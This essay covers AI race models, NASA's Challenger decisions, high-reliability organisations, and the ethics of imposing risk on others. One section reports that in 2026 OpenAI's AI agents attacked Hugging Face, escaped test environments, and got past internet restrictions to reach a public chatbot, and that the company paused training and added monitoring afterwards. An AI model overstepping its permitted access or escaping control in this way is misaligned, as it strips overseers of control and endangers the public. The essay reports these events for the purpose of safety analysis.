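### When other people bear the loss

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but don't have to pay its remaining debts. This encourages investment, but it also lets a company ignore harm that it could never pay for. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of doing 2,000 of harm, and the company has only 50 with which to pay. The company's expected gain is 90 and its expected payment is at most 5, so the project is profitable for it on average even though the expected harm is 200.

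Value to the company = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = +85

Value to society = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

The project is worthwhile for the company if the chance of disaster is below 67%, but for society only if it is below 4.8%. Making the company more cautious would not close this gap. With a risk tolerance (R) of only 50, the company would still value the project at +47, because its own loss is small in every case.

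Compulsory insurance could close the gap. An insurer covering the other 1,950 of harm would expect to pay out 195, and a company that had to pay that much for its policy would drop the project. But no insurer could pay for the collapse of civilisation, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. A company's owners and staff would die in such a disaster too, so limited liability doesn't protect them from it. Their interests still differ from everyone else's because they would receive a much larger share of the gains.

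### Why companies race

Competition can push companies into risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

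A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e and μ both at 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable it is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of success. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 wins the race about 60% of the time, which raises its chance of success to about 54%. The other team has the same incentive, and they keep cutting until neither can gain by cutting further. That happens at

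s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ is larger than en. Here s is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster and each team's chance of success has fallen to 25%. Both would have done better if they had stayed safe.

The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ at 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
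|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. The risk is lower when skimping on safety brings less of an advantage (a higher μ), and extra teams could then even reduce it if each knows only its own capability. Knowing about capabilities adds to the danger because teams adjust their safety levels in response. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning. If all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough of a head start to discourage the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, which makes the risk greatest when the race is close.

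Nobody has measured e or μ for real companies, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism. The teams also choose just once and can't make agreements.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same resources over more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Beyond a critical number, the companies keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI.

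Suppose, for example, that the winner of the race gains 50, every company loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. But a company that stays out while a rival goes ahead expects to lose 40, while one that enters with an even chance of winning expects to lose only 25. Entering is still better than staying out even if it raises the chance of catastrophe to 50%. If nobody raced, every company would get 0. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that companies in this position may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

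Economists disagree about whether greater danger would slow a technology race. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies keep racing if the risk is low, but a higher risk makes it possible for both to limit their pace to what is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which companies rush to deploy, even at an expected loss. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, so waiting does not protect a company from loss. Warnings about AI are more likely to slow companies down if a company that holds back can expect its rivals to do the same.

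Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race between three companies could raise the risk of catastrophe. The estimate uses the AI Futures Project's scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Companies go faster than this because each wants to win the prize and bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to competition for the prize, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

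In Gan's model, making every company use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would lower the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because the companies would still race. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would also slow down, but by less. The model isn't evidence that companies really race this hard, because Gan sets the strength of the contest to reproduce the speed in the scenario. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces that speed.

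### How an organisation gets used to danger

Companies can also take large risks without noticing. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings that sealed it were too cold to work properly.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, while managers put the risk as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

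The 24 successful flights before the accident gave little support to the managers' lower estimate of the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44% chance of being right after those flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found a reason to think it was tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk, so the next damaged ring looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation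 of deviance, and found that people had mostly followed the rules while it happened.

The night before the launch is harder to explain in this way. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and a senior Thiokol executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its advice, and the shuttle took off at about 2°C. Vaughan answers that the engineers' charts did not meet the standard of evidence that everyone at NASA expected. But that standard had shifted the burden of proof to the engineers, who now had to show that a launch was unsafe.

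Vaughan argues that routine had lowered NASA managers' estimates of the risk, and that their tolerance for risk was not unusually high. The problem persisted even after it was known. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating strikes by pieces of insulating foam as a maintenance issue.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few disasters. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, which they called high-reliability organisations. Staff at these organisations trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as warnings. In a crisis, whoever knew most about the problem took charge, whatever their rank.

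On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one often-told case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander diverted the planes in the air to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day he praised the sailor in front of the crew. At NASA, by contrast, people who raised a concern had to prove it.

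The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that such methods were reliable. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he documented a long list of near-disasters involving the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation and seemed very reliable. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and a faulty alarm in Wisconsin sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons.

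Sagan's cases show that a good safety record can owe a lot to luck, but the research on aircraft carriers is still good evidence that organisations don't inevitably let risks build up until disaster occurs. That research applies best where crews repeat the same task thousands of times and see their mistakes quickly. AI companies work with technology that changes within months and, unlike carriers, have competitors that could displace them by moving faster.

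### What AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. A pause alone is weak evidence of a low risk tolerance, since even a company with a high tolerance can benefit from one. In the technology example, success is worth 125, ruin is worth 0 and the chance of ruin is 10%, so going ahead immediately has an expected value of 112.5. If a short pause lowers the risk to 9% and reduces the value of success by 0.5%, pausing first has an expected value of about 113.2. Even a company willing to accept a 20% risk should therefore pause. A pause is stronger evidence of a low risk tolerance when the company gives up more by pausing.

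In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also wrote that tighter security had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

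OpenAI slowed work on its next model to reduce the danger, but only after its safeguards had failed. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all the training in which models used tools. Because OpenAI had not fully measured the risk it was running, its earlier conduct doesn't show that it had chosen to accept that risk. One of OpenAI's new rules reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they should stop the activity.

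OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The wider halt suggests that OpenAI's managers took the failure seriously. It also shows that the August measures were not enough, so the company probably underestimated the risk when it resumed training after the first pause.

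During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont also reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a finished product costs sales, so this is better evidence of a real limit than a promise would be. But OpenAI did not publish the level of risk at which it would have released the model.

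OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of growing pressure over safety. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

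Anthropic's delay differs because no failure prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also reassigned more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment and related projects.

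The six-week delay may have little effect on the danger itself. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. By this measure, a less conspicuous rule that Anthropic is trying out matters more. It requires the company to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic followed this rule throughout the takeoff to far more capable AI, Lifland expects that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

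Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Moving 100 specialists is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic gave up some speed for safety.

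Neither company stopped for good. As with Anthropic's founders, this could be because they believed rivals would be more dangerous, rather than because they were willing to take large risks. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with other companies, but Siddiqui notes that the companies may find it hard to agree on one.

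## Which attitude to risk to use when choosing for others

The people who decide how to develop AI expose everyone else to its risks, and people differ in how much risk they would accept. Doctors and relatives face a smaller version of this problem when they choose for a patient. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2023) imagines a patient with a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it at all.

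The risky treatment shortens the patient's life by 1.8 years on average, so a patient who maximises expected years of life will choose it over a certain loss of two years. In Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², the risky treatment is as bad as a certain loss of 3.4 years, so a patient with that attitude to risk will prefer the certain loss of two. Both choices seem reasonable. Thoma asks which treatment somebody else should choose for the patient, assuming they agree on the probabilities and on how bad each loss would be.

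### Three answers

One answer is that decision-makers may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a doctor may be more cautious than the patient, because the doctor will feel responsible if the patient loses 18 years. Thoma replies that the reason can't be to spare the doctor's feelings, because the doctor would then not be choosing purely for the patient. If the doctor may choose the attitude, it is also unclear why it may be more cautious than the patient's but not bolder. The patient's treatment would also depend on which doctor was on duty.

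This permissive answer fits how people behave. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that people's choices for others have little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. People sometimes take less risk for others than for themselves, and sometimes more. Thoma points out that only the permissive answer avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their duties when they choose for others. This supports the answer only weakly, because people may well be failing in those duties.

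Another answer is that everyone must use the same attitude when choosing for others, whatever attitude they or the patient would prefer. Health economists often do this. They measure how people value different states of health and then maximise the expected total, which in effect ignores risk aversion. With the risky treatment, 1,000 patients like Thoma's would lose about 1,800 years of life in total, compared with 2,000 with the safe one, so a health service that wants to save the most years should offer the risky one. But each patient has only one life, and a cautious patient may not care that the risky treatment saves more years on average. If that patient's attitude is reasonable, overriding it looks paternalistic.

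The remaining answer is to defer to the patient's own attitude. Its defenders argue that a gamble is in a person's interest only if it suits their attitude to risk, or that respect for autonomy requires choosing as the patient would. Thoma thinks the case for deferring depends on what an attitude to risk is. Some philosophers hold that people care about chances for their own sake. If so, a cautious patient who gets the risky treatment loses something they valued, even if the treatment works. Buchak instead sees the attitude as a way of pursuing other goals. On that view, a patient whose treatment works has everything they wanted, so it is harder to say what they have lost.

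Thoma compares this second kind of attitude to a habit of always taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Giving such a shopper the right-hand one does them no wrong. Attitudes to risk may matter more than this habit, since many people see caution or boldness as part of their character. Even so, a cautious person might be happy for a bolder one to act for them. The case for deferring to a patient's attitude to risk is strongest when somebody stands in for a patient who would normally decide alone, and weaker when an official makes a decision that was not the patient's to make.

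### Buchak's default to caution

People choosing for someone else often don't know that person's attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) proposes that they should use the other person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, an acquaintance has a painful shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks a person could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves but should choose ice for the acquaintance, unless a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

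She argues that any choice needs a justification if another would have turned out better, and that the justification must be stronger the worse off the person ends up. Someone in intense pain can ask why they did not get ice, and "it might have been a spasm" is a poor answer. Someone in moderate pain who could have had relief can also complain, but the risk of intense pain is a good answer.

When we don't know a friend's taste in ice cream, we have reason enough to buy chocolate if most people prefer it. But Buchak thinks a majority's willingness to accept a risk is not reason enough to impose it on the friend if a sizeable minority would refuse it.

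Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies the rule to future generations, whose attitudes nobody can know. She compares two policies using made-up figures for their effect on future people:

| | Chance of severe warming | Utility if it happens | Utility otherwise | Expected utility | Value with r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on emissions | 5% | −10,000 | 500 | −25 | −764 |
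| Strict limits | 1% | −10,000 | 0 | −100 | −248 |

Expected utility is higher without limits, but a very cautious person would want strict ones. People alive now lose less from warming, so they may still prefer no limits. Buchak argues that future people should take priority because they are at least as numerous and have more at stake.

Her default is less extreme than it sounds, because she suggests that a reasonable person can care about the worse half of the possible outcomes at most about five times as much as the better half. If r is a power of p, this limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. In the technology example, that exponent lowers the risk cutoff from 20% to about 8%, so even the most cautious reasonable person would accept an 8% chance of ruin if they agreed with the example's values.

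The weak point in Buchak's argument is that it gives less weight to the complaint that somebody was too timid on a person's behalf than to the complaint that they were too bold. She admits that she doesn't know why it should, and relies instead on ordinary practice. For example, a carpool driver needs everyone's permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to make everyone late by fixing them.

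But ordinary practice doesn't always favour caution. *What We Together Risk*, a 2021 blog post, describes a couple in which one partner wanted to stay in Bristol and the other to move to Paris. If the bolder partner had to decide for both at short notice, either choice would be permissible. Lisa Hecht argues that a risk can also be permissible if it gives someone their only chance of a minimally decent life. Buchak's default is therefore most convincing where the cautious option leaves people reasonably well off and the bold one could ruin them.

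### When respecting everyone makes things worse

When a choice affects more than one person, respecting everybody's attitude to risk can mean choosing an option that is certain to produce less total welfare. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) gives an example in which two people can each have a welfare of 5, or a coin flip can decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. If both have the risk function r(p) = p², each values the coin flip at 2.75 and prefers the certain 5. Yet the coin flip is certain to produce a total of 11 instead of 10.

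Someone who values equality can answer that 5 each is the better result anyway, but that answer isn't always available. Suppose Eva is cautious, with r(p) = p², and Max is bold, with r(p) = √p. The table shows what each gets from two plans that depend on a coin flip.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Eva 5, Max 10 | Eva 11, Max 6 |
| Tails | Eva 5, Max 0 | Eva 1, Max 6 |
| Value to Eva | 5 | 3.5 |
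| Value to Max | 7.1 | 6 |

Eva and Max both prefer plan A, which gives Eva a guaranteed amount and Max a gamble. But however the coin lands, the better-off person and the worse-off person each have one unit more under plan B. Anyone who judges results without caring who gets which amount must therefore say that plan B is certain to turn out better. Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that this conflict can arise when people have different attitudes to risk. A planner must then either go against what everyone wants or choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse.

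The conflict can arise even if everyone is equally cautious. Nebel (2020) uses this in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* to criticise Buchak's account of fairness. Buchak imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. If they all use her cautious default, they will give extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. Buchak (2026) still defends a close connection between taking risks for others and distributing benefits among people.

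Nebel tests one version of this idea on two policies for Cat and Dan. This version gives three-quarters of the weight to the worse-off person, and likewise to the worse of two equally likely results.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Score for each result | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 | 32 and 32 | 32 |
| Policy D | Cat 32, Dan 28 | Cat 60, Dan 32 | 29 and 39 | 31.5 |

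The rule picks policy C, but Cat and Dan should both prefer D, which gives Cat 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and Dan 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32. The rule avoids a risk to the overall score that neither of them faces as an individual. This is a serious problem for Buchak, who wants to justify policies to each person. A planner could instead add up what each policy is worth to Cat and Dan separately, but Nebel shows that this method sometimes picks policies that are sure to produce a worse distribution.

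One way to avoid Blessenohl's dilemma is to deny that welfare is all that matters about a result. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, compares a coin flip that gives one of two people 10 and the other 0 with a guaranteed 5 each. If both people are bold, respecting their wishes makes the unequal result better, while if both are cautious, it makes the equal result better. The welfare levels are the same in both cases, so something other than welfare must explain the difference. An earlier paper, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), avoids the dilemma by considering what complaints people would have about a choice, given their attitudes to risk.

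Cibinel also proves that any such theory either fails to respect the value of welfare in some important way or gives some people's welfare priority because of their attitudes to risk, even when no risk is involved. It would be odd to give Eva less medicine than Max because she is more cautious, when both are certain to benefit.

### Using an average attitude

These conflicts mostly don't arise when the risk is human extinction, because everyone alive shares the same fate. But society still can't defer to everyone, because people differ in how much risk they accept. In the technology example, someone who maximises expected utility accepts a risk of up to 20%, while someone with r(p) = p² accepts only up to 10.6%. Society can't satisfy both if the risk is 13%.

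The philosopher Tobey Scharding argued in 2021 that honouring every individual's attitude to risk would be unworkable. Scharding proposed instead that a public risk is justifiable if a person with the population's average attitude would accept it. Suppose half the population maximises expected utility and the other half has r(p) = p². Averaging the two functions gives a cutoff of 14%, so society would accept the 13% risk although half its members would refuse it. Averaging the two cutoffs would give 15.3%, so somebody also has to decide whether to average functions or cutoffs.

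Pettigrew would give extra weight to the more cautious people. If they got three-quarters of the weight, the cutoff in this example would be about 12%, and society would refuse the 13% risk. Giving them extra weight is a reasonable compromise between weighting everyone equally and giving the most cautious a veto, but the theory doesn't determine how large the extra weight should be.

*Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) identifies a more general difficulty. It seems natural that society should become more cautious if its members do, and that it should prefer one gamble to another if everyone does. Hayashi proves that a society that meets both conditions must always copy one individual's attitude to risk, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same. Averaging people's attitudes to risk must therefore break one of the conditions.

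Using the average attitude to risk also requires a group of people whose attitudes can be measured. Buchak objects that people alive today are not a representative sample of future generations, so their average attitude is a poor guide to what those generations would accept.

### People who may never exist

Choices about climate or extinction also affect which people will exist. Mogensen (2024), in the published version of his paper, argues that no known principle extends respect for risk attitudes to such choices. Respecting Eva's and Max's attitudes to risk means working out what each plan is worth to each of them and then combining the two values. Adding up their welfare first and applying a cautious attitude to the total can favor a plan that both reject. But a gamble's value to a person depends on how well off they would be in every possible outcome. If they don't exist in some outcomes,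 they have no level of welfare there, so the gamble's value to them can't be calculated.

Mogensen considers some ways around this. A planner could count only people who are certain to exist, but would then ignore almost everyone in the distant future. Another option, which some philosophers accept, is to give a person who never exists a welfare of 0. Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who doesn't exist could have any level of welfare, and compares this to logic having a temperature.

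The planner could also group the outcomes that contain the same people, work out what the gamble is worth to each person within each group, and then apply the cautious attitude again across the groups. Mogensen rejects this with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three outcomes are equally likely and everyone has r(p) = p². The table shows each person's welfare in two gambles, G and H, which differ only for Csaba.

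| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba in G | Csaba in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 4 | Never exists | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome 3 | 0 | 10 | Never exists | 1 |

H gives Csaba a life worth living in the third outcome and harms nobody, yet the method assigns H a value of only 4.56, compared with 6.67 for G. The value is lower because outcomes 2 and 3 now contain the same three people, so the method treats these outcomes as a gamble for each person and applies a discount for risk that it did not apply in G.

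Mogensen's argument weakens Buchak's case for caution on behalf of future people, and with it the stronger version of Pettigrew's argument about extinction. Pettigrew has replied that people need to justify to others only their attitude to risk, not the whole choice. They could then apply a shared attitude to risk to total welfare, which they can calculate regardless of who exists. Mogensen answers that this would not satisfy two people who both wanted the other option, and he is right that it shows them little respect. But he has shown only that the known principles fail, and someone may find a better one. Other reasons to protect future people, such as the value of their lives, don't depend on respecting their attitudes to risk.

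### Risks that nobody agreed to

Even when everyone affected already exists, choosing the right attitude to risk doesn't settle whether anyone may impose a risk on them without asking. Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if it is justifiable to each person it affects. Ex ante contractualists judge this by each person's prospects before the outcome is known.

Johann Frick defended this view in 2015 with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save them all but will leave each with a limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick thinks the second vaccine is permissible because it offers every child better prospects, even though about 1,000 will probably die. He would not allow a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 known children, since those children would have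 no chance of benefiting.

Critics such as Michael Otsuka object that if some children are almost certain to die, not knowing their names should not weaken their complaints. The reasoning they criticize might also permit drawing lots to choose subjects for a lethal medical experiment, if the results would save enough lives to improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that each step must be justifiable when somebody takes it, and that once the lots are drawn, nobody could justify the experiment to the person who lost.

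Otsuka's objection applies less strongly to a risk of extinction, where nobody dies so that others can benefit. It is harder to show that the gamble improves everyone's prospects. With Bostrom's formula, an 80-year-old did best if superintelligence arrived when the risk was 54%, while a 20-year-old did best at 13%. A launch at a 40% risk might be justifiable to the older person but not to the younger one, who would do better to wait. If people's attitudes to risk count as well, the most cautious person who would lose by the launch has a veto.

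A gamble that is good for everyone can still be wrong if nobody agreed to it. A surgeon wrongs a conscious patient by operating without asking, even if the operation was a good bet. But a rule that everyone must consent to every risk would ban flights over cities.

Governments usually take an approach between these two, since voters authorise representatives to take some risks for them. Buchak notes that a small group can decide for a larger one in this way only if the larger group has agreed, which future people can't do. Most people alive today haven't authorised the heads of AI companies to take risks with their lives either, and good odds don't give those executives that authority.

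## When to trust leaders with the decision

Even if the public authorised a few leaders to decide, it would need reasons to trust them. The best reason is that they know more. In the earlier case, where the chance of ruin was equally likely to be 5% or 40%, learning the true risk before deciding raised the expected value from 100 to 109.4. An insider who knows the true risk can secure that gain for everyone by going ahead only if it is 5%. But an insider willing to accept a 40% risk would go ahead in both cases, and the expected value would fall to 96.9, which is less than the 100 expected if uninformed outsiders decided to hold back.

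People inside AI companies have knowledge of this kind. After OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety see the risks before anyone else. Insiders can also act within minutes, and some of what they know would be dangerous to publish. Their knowledge helps them estimate the risk, but not how much risk other people would accept. It is therefore a better reason to let them stop a project than to let them approve one alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap on scaling works this way, since a company may go slower than the cap but never faster.

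To be trusted with this decision, a leader must have a sound estimate of the risk and a tolerance for it that the people affected could accept. The leader must also not profit from gambles that are bad for everyone else, and must be ready to stop when the evidence turns bad. Failing one of these conditions can be enough to cause a disaster. For example, a leader with a low tolerance for risk might still go ahead after mistaking a 40% risk for a 5% one.

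### When one optimist is enough

Several developers who are all careful and well-meaning can still be dangerous as a group. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine people who can each take some action without the others' consent. They all want what is best for everyone, but each makes some error in judging the action's value. The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful action will go ahead if just one of them overestimates its value enough to take it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-19th century. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

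Suppose an AI system carries a 25% chance of ruin and the cutoff is 20%, so nobody should launch it. Each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. With N developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^N

The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The mistake doesn't require any of them to be reckless or selfish. If errors in their estimates follow a bell curve, a 10% chance of this mistake for each developer implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points. The average estimate is 25%, but the lowest of five estimates averages 20.5%, and the lowest of ten averages 19%.

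Real AI developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are not independent. If they all made the same mistake together, the chance of a launch would stay at 10% however many developers there were. With five developers, the chance is probably between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Developers can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although they may still disagree afterwards.
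- Each developer can correct for the curse by asking how large the risk probably is if everyone else has judged it too high. Sensible bidders at auctions do something similar, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.
- Developers can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following the law, holding a vote or, if a vote is impossible, imagining how it would go.

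In 1974 American microbiologists decided as a group to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

The table applies some of these remedies to five developers whose errors are independent and of the size given above. It includes a system that would be worth launching, with a true risk of 15%.

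| Rule | Chance of launch if the risk is 25% | Chance of launch if the risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may launch if they estimate the risk below 20% | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Anyone may launch if they estimate the risk below 16% | 5% | 99% |
| A majority must estimate the risk below 20% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Everyone must estimate the risk below 20% | 0.001% | 59% |

Correcting for the curse works well here even without a vote. A developer who uses 16% as the limit will often turn down the good system, but one of the other four will almost always launch it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that the curse does not affect all agents. To make the correction, developers need to know roughly how many others could act and how large their errors are. Unanimity is the most cautious rule, but it lets a single pessimist block a good system. Bostrom and colleagues regard this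 as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

Deferring to the group fails if most of the group is mistaken. Suppose each of the five has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a good system. A majority vote would block it 68% of the time, but it would be blocked only 8% of the time if any one of them could approve it alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress seems to have come from people who defied their peers. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who described the urns. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession.

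Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm. The historical record is also a poor guide to extinction risk, because societies survived past mavericks' mistakes and could keep what worked. The case for defiance is therefore strong when someone wants to publish an unpopular idea but weak when they want to launch a system that could kill everyone.

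The result of a vote also depends on who can vote. If only companies that can build superintelligence vote, the electorate excludes anyone who chose not to develop it because they judged it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the electorate might have to include everyone the decision affects, which could change the outcome. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

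### What a leader's answers can reveal

The curse is about mistaken estimates. A leader's risk tolerance is harder to check, because leaders seldom say what odds they would accept. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an exception. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing, double or nothing, on the assumption that the two Earths would not interact, because people from the first might have settled the second anyway. Tsipursky (2022) thinks the vast majority of people would refuse to play even once.

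| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Number of Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | About 1 in 700,000 | About 1 million | 1.49 |

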